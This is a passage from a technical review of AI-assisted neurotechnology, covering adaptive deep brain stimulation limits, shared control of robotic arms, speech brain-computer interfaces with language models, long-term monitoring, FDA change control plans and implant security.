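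Patients' preferences can still conflict with their diaries. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of ADAPT-PD participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours with it than with fixed stimulation. The diaries may not have captured benefits such as steadier days or fewer side effects. Participants may also have liked the idea of a device that responds to them. A clinician should ask such a patient what has improved and look for it in daily life, without assuming that either the diary or the patient is wrong.

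Clinicians' control needs limits too. One researcher in the interviews wanted only authorised people to be able to change the stimulation, and only with the patient's permission each time. Another saw the value of a button that would let a doctor turn a device down remotely, but worried about that much control from a distance. These powers could reasonably be divided as follows:

| Action | Who decides | Condition |
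|---|---|---|
| Move the current within the limits | Device | It records each change |
| Pause and return to fixed stimulation | Patient, or a carer the patient has named | None; the clinic asks about it afterwards |
| Narrow the limits | Patient and clinician | Promptly, once the clinician has checked that symptoms will stay under control |
| Widen the limits or speed up the ramp | Clinician, with the patient's consent | After testing the new settings in the clinic |
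| Follow a different brain signal | Clinician, with the patient's consent | After fresh recordings on and off medication |
| Turn the device down remotely | Clinician | With permission at the time, or in an emergency the patient has agreed to in advance |

### What clinicians need to see

To set sensible limits, a clinician needs to know why the system changed the current. *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only about 9% of studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology used any method for explaining the AI's output. The most common methods scored how much each input contributed to a result.

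That figure matters most for devices with learned decoders. Percept's rule is simple enough to understand without an algorithm to explain it. But understanding the rule is not enough to tell whether the signal is sound. In the worked example, "the current rose because beta power was above 500" accurately explains what happened at 10:45, but it would mislead anyone who did not know that the patient was walking.

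Schopp and colleagues argue that clinicians rarely want every technical detail. They want to know which signals go with which symptoms, and what a change of settings is likely to do. Their proposed dashboard would put these side by side:

- the brain signal, with times;
- the patient's activity and symptoms, from wearable sensors where available;
- the present stimulation settings;
- the AI's recommendation, with its uncertainty, likely benefit, possible side effects and supporting evidence.

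The clinician could mark a recommendation as plausible, unclear or irrelevant. The system would record every case in which the clinician chose something other than what it recommended, to help later reviewers see who had decided what. The patient would get a plain-language display and a way to switch the device off.

Showing activity next to the signal is the most useful part of this proposal, because it would expose the false reading at 10:45. The rest is less certain, because the dashboard is a design illustrated with made-up data, and the researchers have not shown that it improves decisions. Recording disagreements could also pressure clinicians to accept the AI's advice, since they would only have to explain themselves when they disagree with it. A fairer system would sometimes ask them to explain why they agree.

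Outside the clinic, Percept stores the signal as ten-minute averages for up to 60 days. A ten-minute walk and ten minutes of returning stiffness can therefore look identical, and if visits are 90 days apart, the first month's data is lost before the next visit. When patients notice something, they can press a button that saves a 30-second recording across a wide range of frequencies. This recording could help distinguish walking from stiffness, because walking raised power across many frequencies in the Berlin patient, whereas a genuine rise in beta power should appear mainly around the usual peak.

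### Checklist for setting and testing the limits

The clinician should complete these steps with the patient, and with a carer where possible, before the patient goes home on adaptive stimulation. The times and percentages are suggestions.

1. **Test the signal.** Record it on and off medication, and while the patient rests, talks and walks. If movement changes it more than medication does, try another electrode or keep the stimulation fixed.
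2. **Test both currents in both states.** Find out what the minimum does off medication and what the maximum does when medication is working. If no range is safe in both, write down which error is more acceptable and why the patient agrees.
3. **Hold each limit for an hour.** The device may get stuck there, so check speech, balance, mood and involuntary movements, not just stiffness.
4. **Set the thresholds from several days at home.** Include nights, because beta power usually falls during sleep and the current falls with it.
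5. **Provoke a false reading.** Ask the patient to walk briskly for ten minutes and watch where the current goes. If it causes side effects, lower the maximum or change the signal.
6. **Compare the ramp with the patient's reactions.** If the current can reach its maximum before the patient could notice and press pause, the maximum has to be safe without anyone's help.
7. **Practise pausing.** The patient should do it when stiff as well as when moving well, and know that the current may go up. Confirm that the fixed setting still works.
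8. **Cap the total dose where stimulation might be rewarding.** Limit the number of bursts or minutes a day, and keep that limit out of reach of the patient's controller.
9. **Have a second person read back the numbers.** They should check the units and decimal points against the written plan.
10. **Agree when to return to fixed stimulation.** Reasons might include losing the signal, spending more than 80% of the waking day at one limit, or having fewer good hours over two weeks than before. Name the person who will check, and book the date.

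## Keeping the user in command of speech and movement

A user is more likely to notice a robotic arm picking up the wrong cup than a small change in stimulation. But devices that move or speak for their users are harder to supervise in another way, because the AI completes movements and sentences that the user starts. The result looks much the same whether the user or the AI supplied most of it.

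### When the user and the AI disagree

In shared control, a person and an AI steer a machine together. A simple way to do this is to blend their commands, using a rule that *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) sets out:

$$\text{output} = (1-a)\times\text{user command} + a\times\text{AI command}$$

The weight *a* runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the AI does. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that this kind of blending is still common.

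Suppose a user wants the glass of water on the left, but the AI predicts that they want the coffee on the right. The decoder reads a command to move left at 4 centimetres a second, and the AI's command is to move right at 6. Counting rightward movement as positive, the arm's velocity is

$$(1-a)(-4) + a(6) = 10a - 4$$

| Weight a | Velocity (cm a second) | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | Moves slowly towards the water |
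| 0.4 | 0 | Stays still |
| 0.6 | +2 | Moves towards the coffee |

The AI therefore decides as soon as a exceeds 0.4, even though the user's command still has more than half the weight. When the two commands point in opposite directions, with speeds U for the user and P for the AI, the AI decides whenever

$$a > \frac{U}{U+P}$$

A weak brain signal lowers this threshold. If the decoder recovers only 1 centimetre a second of the user's intended movement, the AI's command prevails at any weight above 1/7 (about 0.14). The people who most need assistance would therefore lose control at a setting that looks low. Blending can also produce a movement that neither command would have produced alone. If a vase stands between the glass and the cup, averaging two sensible commands may send the arm into it.

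Choosing a is usually the hard part because it depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the AI is. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) cites user studies suggesting that the AI should do more when the user is struggling and when it is confident of the user's goal. But if the AI infers the goal from the arm's movement, it can count its own push to the right as evidence that the user wants coffee, become more confident, and push harder. Designers can avoid this by having the AI infer the goal from the user's command before blending. They can also cap a. If the user's command and the AI's have the same top speed, a cap below 0.5 ensures that a full-strength command from the user outweighs the AI's, though a user with a weak signal would need a lower cap.

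### The UCLA copilot

The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI copilot from the University of California, Los Angeles, whose robotic arm automatically picks up or places a block once it comes within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable block or target. At that point the copilot stops blending, and *a* in the blending rule jumps to 1. A separate copilot for moving a cursor uses a neural network that learned by trial and error over 1.2 million steps, but the supplement gives no blending weight for it. Anyone approving such a device should ask for that weight or some other measure of how much the AI contributes.

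UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test of the system with four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They wore EEG caps, and a camera showed the AI where the blocks were. In the cursor task, they had to move a cursor to each of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. With the AI's help, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unassisted rate. He also used a robotic arm to move four blocks in about six and a half minutes, which he could not do without the AI.

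The supplement also gives results for a simpler task, moving one block to one target:

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

These are large gains, but the paralysed participant still failed more than two-thirds of the time. The researchers had also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day but excluded them because the EEG decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough. The 3.9-fold gain therefore comes from someone whose signals were already usable. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández adds that there was no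 control group and the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life.

Fernández also says that the AI helps without taking control away from the user. The layout of the table made that easier. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, so the arm could never be within 2.54 centimetres of two at once. It could be that close to both a knife and a fork lying 4 centimetres apart on a dinner table. A rule based on distance also can't distinguish reaching for an object from passing over it. In four of the paralysed participant's seven four-block trials, the researchers used a stricter rule that also depended on his direction of movement. In those trials, the arm did not respond to two targets he had reached, and it once picked up the wrong block.

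### How much autonomy users want

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of robot assistance. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, where each person directed a robot to fetch food or drink. At the lowest level, users steered the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and chose an action by imagining a movement, which an EEG decoder detected. At the middle level, they picked a destination and the robot drove there itself. At the highest level, they only chose a meal and a drink by EEG, and the robot did the rest.

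| | Assisted steering | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time when successful | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

A pair failed by running out of time or by serving the wrong item. No pair ran out of time under full automation, so all five failures must have been wrong items. The difference between 12 and 10 successes could easily be chance, but the type of failure matters because the fully automated system was quick even when it was wrong.

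The decoder was right only 59% of the time in offline tests with two options, where guessing gives 50%. Participants could correct it by clenching their jaw before the robot acted, and a muscle sensor recognised this correctly 96% of the time. A clench did not stop the robot, but made it carry out the other option. If a user notices every wrong guess and the sensor is equally reliable for clenching and resting, the chance of ending up with the right option is

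$$0.59 \times 0.96 + 0.41 \times 0.96 = 0.96$$

The decoder's accuracy cancels out, so the user effectively chooses with their jaw. A person with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be unable to clench their jaw and would then lose the most reliable part of the system. The veto also gives the user no way to reject both options.

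Participants generally preferred full automation, which they found easiest, although they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. They tended to feel more in control with shared autonomy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a lot of computer assistance reduced people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals.

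Healthy volunteers may value control less than people who depend on a robot every day. *SAPS* (2026) describes a study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred to keep control even if they performed less well. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* also notes that users have wanted more control over systems that worked better without it. Because preferences differ this much, users should be able to change the level of help, and clinics should not fix it based on average performance.

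### How a fluent sentence can be wrong

In a speech BCI, the decoder estimates which sounds the user is trying to say. A language model then supplies the probability of different word sequences, and the system looks for the sentence W that best fits both:

$$\text{score}(W) = P(\text{brain signals} \mid W) \times P(W)$$

The first term measures how well the sentence explains the recording, and the second how likely people are to say it.

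Suppose a man who is doing his household accounts tries to say "I need my bills". The sounds b and p use the same lip movement, so the decoder can barely separate "bills" from "pills". The language model, which knows nothing about the accounts, treats "pills" as five times more likely. The numbers are invented:

| Word | Fit with brain signals | Relative likelihood in the sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
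| bills | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| pills | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |

The brain signals favour the right word, but the system gives the wrong one, "pills", a probability of 2.0/2.6, or about 77%. Without a language model, the system might have produced a garbled word, and a carer would have asked what he meant. Instead, the carer hears a clear sentence, perhaps in a copy of the man's voice from before his illness, and fetches his medication. A better language model would make fewer mistakes, but those that remained would sound more plausible.

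Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, has made the most extensive reported use of a speech BCI. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99% accuracy in controlled tests, an average speed of 56 words a minute, and two years of use without researchers present. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that Harrell communicated more than 1.9 million words in that time. At that speed and accuracy, the system gets a word wrong about every 107 seconds.

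The same article gives speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute for two other systems, both from 2023. Each got roughly a quarter of its words wrong, so the faster one produced about 58 correct words a minute, compared with Harrell's 55.

Accuracy is also easier to measure when users copy sentences, because researchers then know the intended words, whereas only the user knows them in free conversation. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant had gone beyond copying and was choosing her own words, including in phone calls with her grandchildren.

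### Keeping private speech private

Trying to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, so a BCI that decodes imagined speech could be more comfortable. But it could also say aloud something the user meant to keep private. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied both possibilities in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025).

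Three of the participants used a BCI that decoded imagined sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, it got between 26% and 54% wrong. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined speech better than chance.

The decoder also detected some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. The researchers had two participants count coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. For this test, they used a language model that treated each number independently, because one that reflected the usual order of numbers could have produced the rising sequence by itself. When participants thought freely about prompts such as a favourite film quote, most of the decoded text was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase.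 Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish those phrases because they could not tell whether the text reflected what the participants were thinking, and anyone who wants to use such a decoder to read thoughts should be equally cautious.

They tested two safeguards. For the first, which applies to BCIs that decode attempted speech, they trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. This was possible because average brain activity differs between trying to speak and only imagining it, even in a man who could move only his eyes. In tests on recorded data, the decoder largely ignored imagined speech and performed as well as before on attempted speech, but they have not yet verified this in live use.

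The second safeguard, for BCIs that decode imagined speech, blocks all output until the user thinks of a keyword. In a live test with one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword's presence or absence 98.75% of the time, which is consistent with one error in 80 attempts. With so few attempts, the true error rate could be nearly 7%. The test also doesn't show how often the system would unlock by accident during a day of ordinary thinking.

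van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, distinguish two kinds of control that are useful here. Executory control protects the user's choice to speak at all, and guidance control helps the words match what the user means. A keyword provides only the first. Someone could unlock the system deliberately, try to say "bills" and still hear "pills". The review found that ways of designing for guidance control remain largely conceptual.

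### When the words are still the user's

Bradford Smith, who has ALS, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, which he uses to control a cursor. In 2025 he told MIT Technology Review that he had asked the chatbot Grok to turn text he had already written into full answers to questions. He said he was responsible for the content but had used AI to draft it. Another time, when a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked an AI suggestion, a bouquet of carrots, and software spoke it in a copy of his voice.

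In the first case, Smith supplied the content and the AI supplied the wording. In the second, the AI wrote the joke and Smith chose it. Neither arrangement is unusual in itself. Politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote, and the words count as theirs because they could have read, changed or refused them.

That comparison depends on how easy it is to refuse a suggestion. A politician can cross out a line in a second, while someone who types slowly through an implant might need a minute to write a better one. The implant user may accept a suggestion that is just good enough, and after months of this their friends may be getting to know the AI's sense of humour instead of theirs. Still, Smith chose the carrot joke and enjoyed it, and it would be patronising to tell a man who can't speak that it was not really his.

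Endorsement should therefore be enough for ordinary conversation, provided the user sees the words before they are spoken or sent, has a practical way to reject them, and has not misled the listener about the AI's part. If there is no time to see the words first, the user needs an easy way to correct them afterwards.

Words that bind the user need more protection. If someone consents to an operation through a speech BCI, the doctor should check the answer without the language model, for example through eye movements. Asking the question both ways also helps reveal whether the system tends to produce agreeable replies. A person who answers yes to "Do you want the operation?" should answer no to "Do you want to go without it?", but a system with that tendency would answer yes to both.

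### What each safeguard costs

Every check takes time or attention. At 56 words a minute, an eight-word sentence takes about 8.6 seconds. The speeds below are calculated by adding an assumed delay to that time, and exclude time spent correcting errors.

| Safeguard | Assumed delay | Words a minute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming every sentence | 2 seconds | 45 | Approval becomes a habit |
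| Choosing from ranked alternatives | 5 seconds | 35 | The right sentence may not be on the list |
| Seeing the AI's confidence | None | 56 | The user has to watch the screen, not the listener |
| Veto before the output | 1 second | 50 | A user who looks away approves by default |
| Off command | None until used | 56 | It stops everything but corrects nothing |
| Slow-Fast gate | 1 second on average | 50 | It may not slow down when the AI is confidently wrong |

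Every system needs an off command that works without the decoder. The other safeguards require the user to check the AI's work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, discuss the objection that this checking turns users into "supervisors rather than beneficiaries", especially when finding a plausible error takes several rounds of clarification. They reply that an AI can show its confidence and ask for clarification only when the input is ambiguous. That would help if the AI's confidence were reliable, but in the example of the bills, the AI assigned 77% confidence to the wrong word.

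The Slow-Fast gate is Nagarajan's proposal for limiting checks to the occasions that need them. At each moment t, it chooses a mode m:

$$m_t = \pi(E_t, U_t, S_t, F_t, G_t)$$

E is the evidence from the decoder, U the uncertainty, S the stakes, F the user's state, such as fatigue, and G the goals that the user or clinician has set. The rule π turns these into one of three modes:

- **Fast:** the evidence is clear and little is at stake, so the AI completes the word or smooths the movement without asking.
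- **Guarded:** the evidence is less certain, so the AI offers ranked alternatives, shows its confidence, asks for a quick confirmation or restricts what the machine can do.
- **Slow:** a mistake could be serious or the uncertainty is high, so the AI asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing or returns control to the user.

The table assumes that 85% of sentences are fast, 10% are guarded and take 5 extra seconds, and 5% are slow and take 10. The average delay is the same as for the veto, but the delays fall on the sentences most likely to cause trouble.

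The gate has to measure uncertainty before the language model resolves it. A 60% to 40% split between "bills" and "pills" should trigger the guarded mode, but the final probability of 77% might not. A strong conflict between the brain signals and the language model should also trigger it.

Judging the stakes is harder, because the gate has to estimate them from the user's words and situation. If it slowed down whenever a conversation turned to money, medicine or a family quarrel, it would delay users just when they most needed to answer quickly. Tired users make more mistakes, but they also find each confirmation more of a burden. Users should therefore be able to see why the gate has slowed down, and to override it when the risk is only to themselves.

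Some users may reasonably prefer speed to fine control and want fewer checks than a designer would choose. When a reply is delayed in conversation, other people start talking or finish the user's sentence. People without implants also misspeak often and correct themselves. Harrell has called it transformative to be able to respond to his daughter, and a fully checked reply might come too late to be part of the conversation. van Stuijvenberg and colleagues argue that current and potential users should help define what a speech BCI is for before designers settle these trade-offs.

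Speed is harder to justify when the listener acts on the words at once, or when a robot is holding a hot drink. A user might choose fast mode for talking with family, guarded mode for work emails and slow mode for anything involving money. The system should not shift towards faster settings by itself just because the user accepts most of its suggestions, since that could lead to what Nagarajan calls neuroadaptive overfitting.

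### A test that separates the user from the AI

If a new version of a BCI performs better, the decoder may have improved or the AI may be doing more of the work. Nagarajan's comparison, which varies the assistance while the decoded brain signals stay the same, can separate the two. For speech, a research team could run it as follows:

1. **Record the intention.** Before each of 200 sentences, the user spells out what they mean by a slower and more reliable method, such as an eye tracker. The team keeps this hidden from the AI.
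2. **Record the brain signals.** The user then tries to say the sentence.
3. **Vary the assistance.** The team runs the same recording through the decoder alone, the decoder with a language model that completes sentences, and a version that completes them only when the evidence is clear.
4. **Show the results blind.** The user sees the outputs in random order on different days, without knowing which version produced them, and corrects anything they would want to change.
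5. **Ask for endorsement.** The user says whether they would be content to have said each final sentence.

Someone else judges success by comparing each uncorrected output with the recorded intention. The team should also mix in a few sentences from unrelated recordings. If the user endorses those too, their endorsement is very weak evidence that an output is correct. This is safe because the system does not say any test sentences to anyone.

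The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Version | Meaning conveyed | Sentences corrected | Sentences endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 58% | 45% | 64% |
| Always completes | 91% | 6% | 79% |
| Completes when the evidence is clear | 89% | 14% | 92% |

The version that always completes conveys the meaning slightly more often and needs the fewest corrections, so a company that looked only at the first two columns of figures would choose it. But users endorse fewer of its sentences. They may be accepting sentences that are close enough not to correct but aren't what they would have said.

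Replaying recordings with a different level of assistance works less well for movement, because the user reacts to what the arm does. Once the arm takes a different path, the recording no longer shows what the user would have tried next. A team can replay the first moments of a reach, but beyond that it has to run live trials with the level of assistance chosen at random. It should record the user's commands and the AI's separately, count how often they disagree, and note each time which command the arm followed and whether the user was glad afterwards that it did.

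## Monitoring, updating and stopping the system

A research team can log every disagreement between a user and an AI during a few weeks of tests, but the user may then live with the device for ten years. In that time the disease may progress, the electrodes may deteriorate and the manufacturer may replace the software several times. Overseers need records that let them work out which of these caused a change in the device's performance, and a way to stop the device that doesn't leave the user worse off.

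### The long-term safety record so far

BrainGate, an American research programme, has one of the fullest safety records for electrodes that penetrate the brain. According to Tu, its investigators followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days and recorded 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. That works out at

$$\frac{68}{12{,}203/365} \approx 2.0\ \text{events per person per year}$$

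About half of these were skin irritation and similar problems where a connector passed through the scalp, so the rate may not apply to fully implanted devices.

There is less evidence for other designs. Four people with electrodes in a vein had no blockage after a year, but a year is too short to show how the vein will react over ten years. Researchers examined 980 electrodes that had spent 2.6 to 5.8 years in three people's brains and found damage to coatings, insulation and tips. The damage did not always match the electrodes' electrical performance, so clinicians cannot infer from a good signal that the hardware is intact.

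Over two to ten years, five other people received stimulation that produced sensations of touch. The current they needed to feel anything rose by an average of 3.67 microamps a year. The researchers kept the sessions short and supervised them closely, so the study does not establish a safe dose for a device that stimulates all day.

Tu proposes keeping one continuous record for each implant, from a baseline before surgery to the end of use. Every centre would collect the same small set of data and add items for its type of device, such as vein scans for electrodes in a vein. Scheduled visits would pick up slow changes, and certain events would trigger a review between visits. A user with a new seizure or fever would need a doctor promptly. If only the signal had changed, a technician would first repeat the measurement under the same conditions, and a clinician would examine the user if the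 change persisted or nobody could explain it.

Nobody has yet tested whether this framework improves care. Tu declines to set visit intervals or thresholds for removing an implant, because the evidence does not support them.

### What to record

The table adapts Tu's proposed dataset to devices in which an AI acts for the user.

| Record | What it helps an overseer find out |
|---|---|
| Stimulation delivered, including time spent at each limit | Whether the dose is creeping up or the controller is stuck |
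| Amount of AI assistance | Whether the user or the AI is doing more of the work |
| Overrides, such as pauses, rejected sentences and corrections | Where the AI and the user disagree |
| Software version, with start and stop dates | Whether a problem began with an update |
| Symptoms, sleep and mood, starting before surgery | Whether the user is better off |
| Activities that now depend on the device, and the burden on carers | What the user would lose if it stopped |
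| Reports from someone close to the user | Changes the user has not noticed |

Some of these records are ambiguous on their own. For example, overrides might become rarer because the AI has improved or because the user has stopped checking it. A clinic can find out which by asking the user to review a sample of old outputs carefully. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* also recommends that BCI trials track repeat operations, infections and how often devices need replacing.

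Software dates are easy to neglect. Suppose 100 people use a device for a year and have 12 episodes of dangerous mood change between them. One a month may look like a steady background rate. But suppose the manufacturer updated the software after ten months, and six of the episodes came afterwards:

$$\frac{6}{100 \times 10} = 0.6\% \text{ a month before}, \qquad \frac{6}{100 \times 2} = 3\% \text{ a month after}$$

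If the true rate had stayed the same, there would be less than a 1% chance of six or more of the 12 episodes falling in the last two months. A clinic that recorded only the year's total would miss this cluster.

### Why the user may not notice a change

Users can report pain or a wrong word at once, but they have nothing to compare a gradual change with. If someone's mood rose by 0.05 points a week on a ten-point scale, it would rise by only about 0.6 points between two visits 90 days apart, but by 2.6 points over a year. Clinicians should therefore compare each answer with the baseline from before surgery as well as with the previous visit. Stimulation may also have altered the judgement users rely on when they answer.

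Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that users cannot directly observe how an AI interprets their brain signals. They propose building a "guardian model" into AI systems that read the brain, to help keep those systems loyal to the user. Software could search millions of adjustments for unusual patterns, which no clinician has time to do. But the guardian would need information from outside the brain recording, because the same misleading signal could cause errors in both the controller and the guardian.

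A partner or friend can supply some of that information. They can watch for the warning signs listed on the user's consent form, and the user should be able to see what they report. A user who lives alone might instead have a monthly call from a nurse who knew them before the operation.

### Turning the device down on purpose

A clinic can learn more by lowering the stimulation or the AI's assistance for an agreed period and observing the effects, but this can be dangerous. In 2016, Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues reported on 16 patients with depression who alternated between real and sham DBS without knowing which they were receiving. Their depression was clearly worse under sham, which was good evidence that the stimulation was helping. In a study published in 2012, Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues ended a similar withdrawal phase after only three patients because of ethical concerns.

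If symptoms return after a device is switched off, that alone does not show that the device has made the user dependent in a harmful sense. People's blood pressure may rise when they stop taking tablets for it, usually because they still need them. Symptoms that became worse than they were before the implant would be more worrying, as would the loss of a skill that the user had left to the AI.

A drop in a user's performance without AI assistance can have several causes. Suppose a speech BCI conveys 60% of a user's test sentences without its language model in January, but only 40% in July. The user may have become less careful because the AI usually fills the gaps. A disease such as ALS may have progressed, or the decoder may no longer fit the user's signals. The team should recalibrate the decoder and repeat the test before concluding that the AI's assistance caused the decline.

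These tests need limits of their own:

- The clinician lowers stimulation in small steps, with staff available and someone staying with the user.
- The user and clinician agree in advance which symptoms will end the test, and choose ones that appear well before a crisis.
- The test lasts long enough for the effects of stimulation to fade, which may take minutes for tremor but weeks for mood.
- Users practise with less assistance on unimportant messages, and keep their usual way of calling for help.

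For someone who has attempted suicide during earlier episodes of depression, the information may not be worth the risk. Their clinic would instead have to rely on records and on people who know the patient.

### When most alarms are false

An alarm could prompt a review before a mood change becomes dangerous. Suppose software checks each user's records once a week, and in any given week 1% of users have a dangerous change in mood. The alarm detects 90% of these changes (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 95% of the other users (its specificity). Among 1,000 users, it produces

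$$0.90 \times 10 = 9 \text{ true alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \times 990 = 49.5 \text{ false ones}$$

The share of alarms that are true is therefore

$$\frac{9}{9 + 49.5} \approx 15\%$$

Because dangerous changes are rare, about 85% of alarms are false even though the alarm performs well on both of its measures. It also misses one of the ten people in danger, so a week without an alarm does not prove that someone is well.

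An alarm should therefore alert a person rather than automatically turn the stimulation down. Automatic reductions would interrupt treatment for about 50 people a week who did not need a reduction. A reasonable compromise is for an alarm to stop the software from widening its own limits or raising a mood-related dose until someone has reviewed the case.

The reviewer should be a nurse or clinician who can see the records and phone the user and the user's named contact. Users should see their alarms too, but should not be able to dismiss one alone, since a person who is becoming manic may feel better than ever. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 58.5 alarms a week would take nearly 15 hours, and the manufacturer must fund those hours for the alarm to be a real safeguard.

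If the phone call also detects 90% of real changes and clears 90% of false alarms, the reviewer would refer 8.1 true cases and about 5 false ones for urgent assessment. About 62% of referrals would then be justified. However, the two stages together would miss nearly two of the ten people in danger, while the software alone would miss one. They could miss more if the same people tended to mislead both the software and the caller, as someone who sounds cheerful and persuasive might.

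A weekly check is also slow, since a change that can begin on any day will have gone on for three or four days on average before the next check. Daily checks would find changes sooner, but if 5% of well users set off the alarm each day, there would be about 350 false alarms a week. A same-day call would be a sensible target for ordinary alarms, but any mention of suicide needs an immediate response. Users also need an emergency number that works whether or not the alarm has gone off.

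### Changing the software

A manufacturer that wants fewer false alarms may retrain the software on new data. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness usually needs a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plans are optional, according to the FDA.

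FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out a three-part plan in which the manufacturer describes the planned software changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits, including their combined effect. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts. A decoder that learns from new recordings changes its software in this sense, but a controller that moves the current between fixed limits does not.

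The plan can cover better performance on the same kind of signal, compatible new equipment, or a better fit for a particular group within the approved population. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For brain devices, the division would probably look like this:

| Proposed change | Without a new submission? |
|---|---|
| Retrain a beta-power detector so that walking misleads it less | Possibly, if the plan specifies it |
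| Accept the same signal from a newer sensor | Possibly, if the plan specifies it |
| Start predicting relapses when the device previously only detected them | No, unless FDA has reviewed that claim |
| Use a Parkinson's stimulator to treat depression | No, because the intended use has changed |

The FDA may reject a change to a risky device that it would allow in a safer one, and it encourages implant makers to discuss their plans early. It will consider updates that software makes automatically and updates tailored to individual patients. For automatic updates, it suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change.

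Before releasing an update, the manufacturer should test it on data not used in training and compare it with both the original version and the latest one. Comparing it only with the latest would let small losses accumulate. If the manufacturer accepted a loss of one percentage point in sensitivity each time, an alarm that started at 90% sensitivity could fall to 80% after ten updates and still pass every test.

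The manufacturer also has to set the passing score in advance. If an update fails, the company should record the failure and not release the update, unless it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan and the update passes a new test. One of FDA's examples is a hospital monitor whose maker wants fewer false alarms without losing too much sensitivity. The mood alarm shows why both measures matter. If an update raised specificity to 98% but cut sensitivity to 70%, the share of alarms that were true would rise from 15% to about 26%. The company could advertise this as an improvement, even though the alarm would now miss three of the ten people in danger.

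The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events after each update, and whether users can opt out. It also asks whether there will be a plan to return devices to an earlier version, "if applicable", but does not require one. Brain devices should have such a plan. The manufacturer should keep the previous version available, rehearse switching back to it, and name who can order the switch. Switching back may still take time, because the user may have adapted to the new decoder and the old one may no longer fit their signals.

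Releasing an update to a few users first helps catch common faults but not rare ones. If an update seriously harmed 1 user in 200, a first group of 50 would have only a 22% chance of including anyone it harmed. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 600 users, and most implant trials have a few dozen participants at most. *From trade-offs to translation* (Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues, 2026) describes changing systems of this kind as a considerable challenge for existing regulation.

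The rules are still developing. FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) proposes a similar approach for devices in general. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, which would matter for speech BCIs with language models. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI within its 2027 fiscal year and to finalise broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use.

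### Securing wireless links and updates

A wireless link lets a clinic adjust an implant without surgery, but an attacker might use it to change the stimulation or steal recordings. The implant should encrypt what it sends, accept commands only from equipment it can authenticate, and check that each update comes from the manufacturer. It should also store its absolute limits where no remote command can change them. Emergency doctors still need to be able to stop the implant safely, so it might let them do this with a tool they hold close to the patient's body.

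Someone could also corrupt the software by tampering with its training data, and FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. Going back to an earlier version may bring back a security weakness that the update fixed, so the manufacturer should maintain a patched copy of the old version.

### When stopping does harm

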